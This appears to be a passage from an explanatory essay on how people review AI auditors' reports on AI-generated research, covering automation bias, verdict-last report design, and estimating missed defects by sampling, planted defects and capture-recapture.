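In the meal experiment, the simulated AI listed the ingredients it had recognised in a photograph, and its mistakes came from leaving out the one with the most carbohydrates. Participants could catch these mistakes by comparing a short list with the photograph, yet those who saw the suggestion at once mostly followed it. Those in the delayed designs saw the same explanation and did better. Making a suggestion easy to check is therefore not enough, and people also seem to need a reason to check it.

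An easy check must also test the right claim. The line numbers in the false flag about OpenAI's model names led only to the code. A better flag would also link to evidence of which models OpenAI offers and include a description of what would prove the flag wrong, such as a current list containing those names.

### Confidence scores, risk grades and gaps

In the DeepMind work, people shown an AI judgement with its confidence score still relied on the judgement too much. The scores gave them reason to be sceptical, since no score in the set of 280 was above 62% and the scores were fairly well calibrated, meaning that the AI was right about as often as they implied.

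The scores were more useful for dividing the work. When the researchers accepted the AI's rating if its confidence was above 62% and otherwise used a majority vote of unaided people, accuracy on all 1,918 sentences was 89.3%, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. Giving those people the quotations raised it to 91.3%. A journal could use an auditor's confidence to decide which flags a person must check, without showing that person the scores. This wouldn't help with defects the auditor missed, because they have no score.

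An overall risk grade gives reviewers very little to check. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (Zhu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-5-mini to rate 1,441 conference papers. The model rated weaker papers higher than human reviewers had, and its ratings changed with the review instructions. Auditing is a different task, but if audit grades follow the same pattern, they will be most misleading for the research that most needs attention.

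Scientists may also use review scores to decide which papers to read. *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (Pal and Mueller, 2026) describes a dashboard that colours AI-generated papers by machine review score to help scientists choose which to inspect. In its example of 103 papers, about three quarters scored between 5 and 6, and it suggests spending more effort on borderline papers than on the collection as a whole. This makes sense if the scores are accurate, but if weak papers receive inflated scores, some of the worst will look clearly acceptable and nobody will open them.

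Apparently no experiment has tested whether it helps reviewers to see a list of what the auditor did not examine. Such a list should help, because it shows reviewers where the auditor had no chance of finding a defect. But reviewers could also take it to mean that everything else is fine. To prevent that, the report should state how the auditor examined each part it did examine, since reading a script gives weaker evidence than running it.

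### Accountability and training

In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, a follow-up to their flight-simulator experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that participants showed less automation bias when they were held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

How reviewers behave probably depends on which decisions they must explain. If an editor asks only why the reviewer dismissed a flag, the safest course is to uphold every flag, and nobody would ask about the files the reviewer never opened. A fairer rule would require the reviewer to give a reason for upholding or dismissing each flag and to list the unflagged files they read. A cash bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect in the emissions experiment, so a reward may not be a substitute for requiring reviewers to explain their decisions.

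General training in AI seems to offer limited protection. The doctors in Pakistan made many errors after 20 hours of such training, and repeated warnings did not prevent overreliance in the DeepMind study. Training on a particular auditor's failures is more promising because reviewers rarely see what the auditor misses. They could review old projects with known defects, read the auditor's clean reports on them, and then learn what it missed. Jain and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that people work better with AI when they learn its strengths and weaknesses, but no one appears to have tested this with audit reports.

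### A framework with fixed human decisions

*Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* combines several of these ideas in one procedure. Its premise is that software checks only what someone gives it. For example, a statistics program can correctly report a significant result for a test that differs from the one in the paper. The procedure therefore involves confirming both that the check ran correctly and that it addressed the author's claim.

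The work has four stages, numbered from 0, and a person decides at four points:

- Stage 0: the researcher states the claims, what would count as success, and how to read any ambiguous wording (the first decision). The AI then produces the result.
- Stage 1: several tools check a frozen list of claims. The AI writes each tool's code afresh from that list, then translates the code literally back into words.
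- Stage 2: an auditor compares each check with its claim. The researcher confirms which readings were intended (the second decision) and rules on each mismatch (the third).
- Stage 3: a report records which decisions came from the person and which from the AI. The researcher accepts or rejects the verdicts and settles borderline attributions (the fourth decision).

The Stage 2 audit has nine steps. The auditor (1) takes the frozen claims, (2) extracts the claims again from the source, (3) maps each claim to the check that covers it, (4) looks for technical traps, such as a dropped subset of the data, (5) puts each check into plain words, (6) alters one assumption or number at a time and reruns the check, (7) compares its map with the one from Stage 1, (8) logs every mismatch, and (9) proposes a verdict for each claim. Step 6 is particularly useful because a check that still passes after a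 change that should matter doesn't depend on what the auditor changed.

There are five possible verdicts: the check is faithful to the claim, it proves the claim by a different argument, it establishes a different statement, the question is undecided, or an honest attempt to prove the claim has failed. The auditor must also log any claim that nobody checked as a major deviation.

The published example tests the statement that the largest value of *xe*^(−*x*), for *x* ≥ 0, is 0.37. The true maximum is 1/*e*, about 0.368. The system tested two readings of the statement and found it false if 0.37 is exact and true if 0.37 is rounded. The researcher would then say which reading they meant.

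Seeing the results before choosing a reading can bias the researcher, who already knows which reading succeeded. They could commit to a reading at the first decision, but only if they notice the ambiguity in time. A simple improvement would be to show the two readings without their results, ask the researcher to choose one, and then reveal the results.

The framework also suggests giving less attention to claims that different kinds of tools have proved and whose translations match exactly. It acknowledges that if every tool misread a claim in the same way, the claim would show no sign of a problem, and only a person who knows the intended meaning would notice the error.

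The example covers two short claims and stops after Stage 1, so it doesn't show the audit or the final report. The framework's developers have not measured how many mismatches it finds, how much time it saves or adds, or what a careful reader would find without it.

### A report with the verdict last

Suppose an AI system claims that a new way of altering training images improves a classifier. An invented audit report in the usual layout might begin like this:

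> Risk: LOW. The code implements the method as described, and the recomputed accuracy is consistent with the paper. Files for two of the three runs are missing, which is a minor issue.

A reviewer could easily stop there. The version below describes the same audit, with its scope and gaps first:

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Claim, in the paper's words | "Our method raises mean test accuracy over three runs from 81.2% to 83.9%." |
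| Examined | Read the training script and settings for run 1. Recomputed its accuracy from the saved predictions: 84.1%. Did not repeat the training. |
| Not examined | The original method's runs (no logs supplied). Runs 2 and 3 (no files). The script that removed 4,100 images before training. The source of the test labels. Anything done before logging began. |
| Reviewer's entry, before reading on | Does the examined material support the claim? Which missing item matters most? |
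| Finding | The results folder contains one run, but the paper reports three. To check, open the folder. The finding is wrong if the other runs are stored elsewhere. |
| Verdict | The saved predictions support 84.1% for run 1. They do not show that the new method beats the original. |

The report no longer includes a risk grade because the auditor saw only half of the comparison. The reviewer writes their entry after reading the list of gaps, so they know what to ask for, but before seeing the finding and the verdict. Here the obvious request is for the original method's logs, which would show whether that method trained for as long as the new one.

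## Estimating what remains by sampling, planted defects and overlap

A reviewer who has a list of what the auditor did not examine must still estimate how many defects remain in the parts the auditor examined but did not flag. The reviewer can check a random sample of those parts, plant known defects and count how many of them people find, or compare two independent lists of findings. The examples below use an invented repository of AI-generated research with 600 unflagged functions.

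### Checking a random sample

Once the auditor has finished, the reviewer numbers the unflagged functions, uses a random-number generator to pick 60, and checks those 60 thoroughly. The selection is random because people picking by hand favour functions that look short or suspicious, and the result would then apply only to functions like those.

Suppose all 60 are sound. If a share *x* of all the functions were defective, the chance of drawing *n* sound ones would be about (1 − *x*) to the power *n*. This falls to 5% when *x* is about 3/*n*, which is therefore the 95% upper limit on the defect rate. Here the limit is 5%, so about 30 of the 600 functions could still be defective. (The exact figure is about 27, because the reviewer has already cleared a tenth of them.)

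That is a weak guarantee for so much work, and lowering the limit to 1% would require reviewing 300 functions. But the sample rules out a very high defect rate. If a fifth of the functions were defective, the chance of drawing 60 with no defects would be about one in 650,000. If the reviewer finds one defective function among the 60, the best estimate for the whole repository is 10 defective functions, and the upper limit is about 45.

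A clean sample also reveals little about the auditor's detection rate. If the auditor had correctly flagged 12 other defective functions, it could have missed anywhere from none to about 30, so its detection rate could be anywhere from 29% to 100%. *Economic Policy Uncertainty Index for Poland* (2026) faced the same difficulty in auditing a dictionary that picks out relevant newspaper articles. It could estimate the share of correct flags to within 3 or 4 percentage points from 480 flagged articles, but it considered 120 unflagged near misses too few for a usable estimate of what the dictionary had missed. It also warns against testing a revised dictionary on the sample that prompted the revision, and the same warning applies to revising an auditor's instructions.

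The 3/*n* rule assumes that the reviewer recognises every defect in the sampled functions. If they recognise only a share *u* of the defects, the limit rises to 3/(*nu*). When 60 sampled functions appear sound, the limit for the whole repository is 60 defective functions at *u* = 0.5 and 100 at *u* = 0.3. A close check of one function should catch more than a general read-through, but not everything. A second person could check the same functions independently to show how much the first misses. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) develops estimates for two imperfect inspectors.

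A limit from one project does not carry over to the next, even with the same auditor, because the limit also depends on how common defects were before the audit. Suppose an auditor flags a fifth of the functions and catches 60% of the defective ones. The share of unflagged functions that are defective is then 2.5% if 5% of all functions are defective, and 10% if 20% are. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) derives the same dependence for language-model answers that people release without review.

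### Choosing the units

The reviewer can sample functions, files, experimental runs or claims in the paper. Files are awkward units because one may have 20 lines and another 2,000. Functions are more even in size, but some defects arise only from how functions interact. One function might rescale the data using the average of the whole dataset, and another might then split the data into training and test sets. Each looks correct alone, but together they leak information about the test data into training. A reviewer who traces a claim from the paper back to the raw data is more likely to notice this. Tracing a claim takes much longer than checking a function, but if the paper has only 15 numerical claims, the reviewer may be able to check them all.

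Some units also matter more than others. Suppose 20 of the 600 functions produce the main result, because they split the data, compute the scores or run the statistical test. A plain random sample of 60 would include only about two of them. The reviewer could instead check all 20 and sample 40 of the remaining 580. If all 60 are sound, up to about 43 of the 580 could still be defective. That is a weaker limit than before, but the reviewer will have checked every function behind the main result.

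The reviewer should therefore count each defect found in the 40 sampled functions as 14.5 defects (580/40), and each defect found in the first 20 as one. *Governance by Evidence* (2025) uses similar weights to check an automated analysis of 19,405 publications. People audited 1,000 of them, drawn from two databases, and weighted each by the size of its group divided by the number sampled from that group. After the audit, the researchers multiplied their main automated counts by about 0.42.

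### Planting known defects

To measure *u* directly, someone other than the reviewer makes a copy of the repository, inserts ten defects in functions the auditor did not flag, and keeps a private list of them. The reviewer reads the audit report and reviews the copy as usual. If the reviewer finds three of the ten, *u* is 0.3.

The same review gives an estimate of the real defects. Suppose the reviewer also found four real defects in the unflagged part. If real defects are as easy to find as planted ones, that part had about 4/0.3, or 13, real defects, and about nine remain. Mills proposed this method for software testing in 1972, according to *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001).

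Ten planted defects give only a rough estimate. If reviewers find three of the ten, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 7% to 65%, so the four real defects they found could be part of a total anywhere from about six to sixty.

It is better to plant the defects before the audit. If someone plants 25 and the auditor flags 15, its detection rate on them is 60%, and the other ten can be used to test the reviewer. The auditor is known to have missed those ten, whereas it might easily have caught defects added after the audit.

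The main difficulty is making planted defects realistic. Briand and colleagues cite an objection by Musa and others that planted defects are much easier to find than real ones. Suppose the reviewer finds 30% of planted defects but only 10% of real ones. If the reviewer found four real defects, the 30% rate would give an estimate of about 13 real defects in total, when there are probably about 40.

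One remedy is to reuse real mistakes. For the inspection experiments that Briand and colleagues analysed, the organisers took requirements documents and put back errors that people had made while writing them or had found later in development. The logs and version history of AI-generated research may contain mistakes that the AI system made and then corrected. These are more natural than invented defects, but perhaps still too easy to find, since the system found them itself.

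Changing the code but not the results can also reveal a planted defect. The person planting it should rerun the affected experiments and update the logs and the paper's numbers.

After the review, that person has to separate the real findings from the planted ones before anyone writes to the authors or makes a decision. The reviewer should never work on the only copy. Without these precautions, a planted defect could lead to the rejection of a sound paper or end up in the published code.

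### Fake threats in airport screening

Many countries already require airports to do something similar with Threat Image Projection, which Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) describe in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. The system inserts a picture of a gun or explosive into the X-ray image of a real bag. If the screener spots it, the system immediately identifies the threat as fake, so nobody searches the bag for it. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take further training.

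Screening is hard partly because real threats are rare, and people miss a larger share of targets when targets seldom appear. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which participants missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when 1% did. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, searchers look at fewer objects when targets are rare and decide sooner that nothing is there. Trained radiologists and security officers also show the low-prevalence effect.

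A good auditor could make this problem worse for a reviewer. Suppose 30 of the 600 functions in another repository are defective and the auditor flags 24 of them, with no false flags. Only six of the remaining 576 functions are defective, or about 1%. The reviewer may then find a smaller share of those six because defects are rare, even without trusting the auditor too much. To separate the effect of rarity from that of excess trust, researchers could give two groups the same repository with the flagged defects repaired, and tell only one group that an auditor had examined it.

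It is unclear how strong the effect is in code. The experiments mostly involve looking at a picture for a few seconds, whereas a reviewer has to work out what a function does.

Becker and colleagues tested whether planting targets helps people find more of the real ones. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, and only 10% of the ordinary displays contained a T. When the researchers added 50 displays with feedback, many or all of which contained a T, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, and false alarms stayed rare.

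In the second experiment, students looked for either a T or an O. When every planted target was the same letter, they got better at finding that letter but no better at finding the other. Eye tracking in a third experiment showed that planted targets led people to look first at items resembling the letter planted most often, but not to examine more of the display, which may explain the result. If this carries over to code, a reviewer who often meets planted indexing errors may get better at finding them and still miss leaked test data.

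The benefit also complicates the measurement, because ten planted defects in a repository with six real ones make defects much more common than usual. The reviewer may search better than they normally would, and if so, *u* will be too high. Planting one defect in each of 40 projects would disturb the search less. If reviewers found 12 of the 40, the estimate would still be 0.3, and the confidence interval would narrow to about 17% to 47%.

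Becker and colleagues list several simpler remedies for the low-prevalence effect that have failed: a forced delay before answering, video recording of the searchers, and live feedback on which parts of the display they had not yet looked at. The failure of live feedback is a reason to doubt that giving reviewers a list of unopened files would be enough to make them search those files well.

*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image. Adding a second independent reviewer takes more work than planting a few defects, but it makes it possible to estimate how many defects both reviewers missed.

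### Comparing two lists of findings

In 1975 the mathematician George Pólya considered two proofreaders who check the same text separately. Write *A* for the number of errors the first finds, *R* for the number the second finds, and *B* for the number they both find. His estimate of all the errors in the text was

total = *A* × *R* / *B*

Biologists use the same calculation, called *capture-recapture*, to count animals. They catch some animals, mark and release them, then check what share of a second catch is marked.

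In an audit, the auditor acts as the first proofreader and the reviewer as the second. Suppose the auditor finds 12 real defects, and a reviewer who has not seen the report finds 10, of which 6 are also on the auditor's list. The reviewer found half of the auditor's defects, so the reviewer's 10 are presumably half of all the defects, which gives an estimated total of 20. Together they found 16 different defects, so an estimated 4 remain.

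Now suppose there really are 20 defects, and the reviewer reads the report first. They again find 10, but 9 of these come from the report.

| | Reviewer works independently | Reviewer reads the report first |
|---|---|---|
| Found by the auditor | 12 | 12 |
| Found by the reviewer | 10 | 10 |
| Found by both | 6 | 9 |
| Found by at least one | 16 | 13 |
| Estimated total | 20 | 13.3 |
| Estimated to remain | 4 | 0.3 |
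| Actually remaining | 4 | 7 |

A reviewer who reads the report first and anchors on it leaves three more defects undiscovered than an independent reviewer does, but the estimate of what remains falls almost to zero. The formula assumes that the reviewer finds the same share of the defects the auditor missed as of the defects it flagged. The independent reviewer found half of each. The reviewer who read the report found 9 of the 12 flagged defects (75%) but only 1 of the 8 missed ones (12.5%). The formula applies the 75% to both groups, so it underestimates how many defects remain.

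The anchored estimate also looks more precise. With the usual formula for the margin of error, the independent reviewer's 95% interval runs from 16 defects, the number already found, to about 25. The anchored reviewer's interval is only 13 to about 14.5, which excludes the true total. Thelin, Petersson and Runeson (2002), in *Confidence intervals for capture-recapture estimations in software inspections*, recommend reporting intervals because they are more informative than single estimates. This is good advice when reviewers are independent, but the anchored reviewer's interval would make a wrong estimate more convincing.

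Reviewers can solve this by recording their findings before they open the report, as in the verdict-first procedure. Only that first list should go into *R* and *B*. Anything they add later still counts as a found defect, but it can't be used to estimate the total.

The lists should also contain only confirmed defects. If eight false flags stayed on the auditor's list, *A* would be 20 and the estimated total would be 33. The same defect can also appear in both lists under different descriptions, which is why two people had to merge the inspectors' lists in the data that Briand and colleagues used.

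Specialisation can instead make the estimate too high. If the auditor looks mainly at code and the reviewer mainly at the study's design, they might share only two findings, and 12 × 10 / 2 gives an estimated total of 60. The low overlap then shows only that they looked for different things. Separate estimates for coding and design defects are safer, provided both the auditor and the reviewer looked for each kind.

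The estimate is also less reliable when the numbers are small, and the formula gives no answer when there are no shared findings. Chapman's correction, (*A* + 1)(*R* + 1)/(*B* + 1) − 1, still works in that case and gives about 19 for the independent reviewer. Klazar (2025), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, proved that Pólya's estimate is usually close when the proofreaders are independent and the text has many errors. But for proofreaders who find 60% and 50% of errors, his theorem guarantees an estimate within 20% of the truth, 95% of the time, only if there are more than 25,000 errors. The estimate will usually do better than that, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this accuracy for a repository with 20 defects.

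### How the estimates have performed

Researchers began using capture-recapture for software inspections in 1992, according to *Capture recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*. Briand and colleagues later tested several versions of the method on eight requirements documents, each with 15 to 29 known defects. Six to eight software professionals at NASA had inspected each document independently. The researchers grouped the inspectors into teams of different sizes and compared each team's estimate with the true number of defects.

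The estimates were generally too low. No version of the estimator was accurate enough to use with two or three inspectors. The best version for three inspectors was typically 27% too low, and some others occasionally produced enormous overestimates. Results improved with four or more inspectors, especially for versions that allow some defects to be harder to find than others. An audit with one auditor and one reviewer has only two inspectors, well short of four.

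Capture-recapture estimates can be too low or too high. *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, by Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, also found underestimates, and improved the estimates with a correction based on experience. *Evaluation of capture recapture models* (2008) used naturally occurring defects in real requirements documents from a student course, and found that the estimates were too low after one inspection and too high after a second.

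A team may not need an exact count to decide whether to inspect something again. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999) studied this decision in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* by simulating pairs of inspectors, varying their ability and the difficulty of the defects. Decisions based on Chapman's estimator were better than never reinspecting, which was the usual practice in industry. This is a modest standard, because a review of earlier studies found that inspections caught only 57% of defects on average. The simulated inspectors worked separately, so the result doesn't apply to a reviewer who has read the audit report.

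Two checkers can work independently and still miss the same kinds of defect. Both will find the easy ones, so the overlap is large and the estimate is too low, as it is with anchoring. For the lists that Claude and GPT-5.4 produced in Song's test, the formula gives 56 × 64 / 35, or about 102 errors. By that estimate, 17 errors remained after both reviews, but the actual number was 65 of the 150 planted.

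The overlap between two very different checkers gave a better estimate in Dong's study of data tables. The validator, an ordinary program, flagged 92 of the 140 faulty tables and the language model flagged 65, with 45 in common. These counts give an estimate of 133 faulty tables. The accuracy may be partly luck, because each checker was good at finding some faults that the other missed, which can offset the effect of faults that both find easily.

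Repeated readings by one auditor gave a much worse estimate. In Dong's eight readings of general code, the auditor flagged 33 of the 110 faulty functions, 17 of them only once. Briand and colleagues recommend a version called the jackknife. With *k* readings, its simplest form adds (*k* − 1)/*k* times the number of defects found exactly once to the total number found. That gives 33 + 17 × 7/8, or about 48, which is less than half of the 110. The repeated readings helped find more defects, but they did not give a useful estimate of how many the auditor could not detect.

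*One note in three* (2026) has the same limitation on a larger scale. It used twelve machine passes to look for errors in each of 565 medical notes written by AI products. The study presents its counts as minimums because they leave out any error that none of the passes proposed.

Random sampling avoids part of this problem because it can select a function that no checker found suspicious, but the reviewer still has to recognise any defect in it. For faults that depend on specialist knowledge, a small sample checked by a specialist may therefore be more useful than a larger one checked by a non-specialist.
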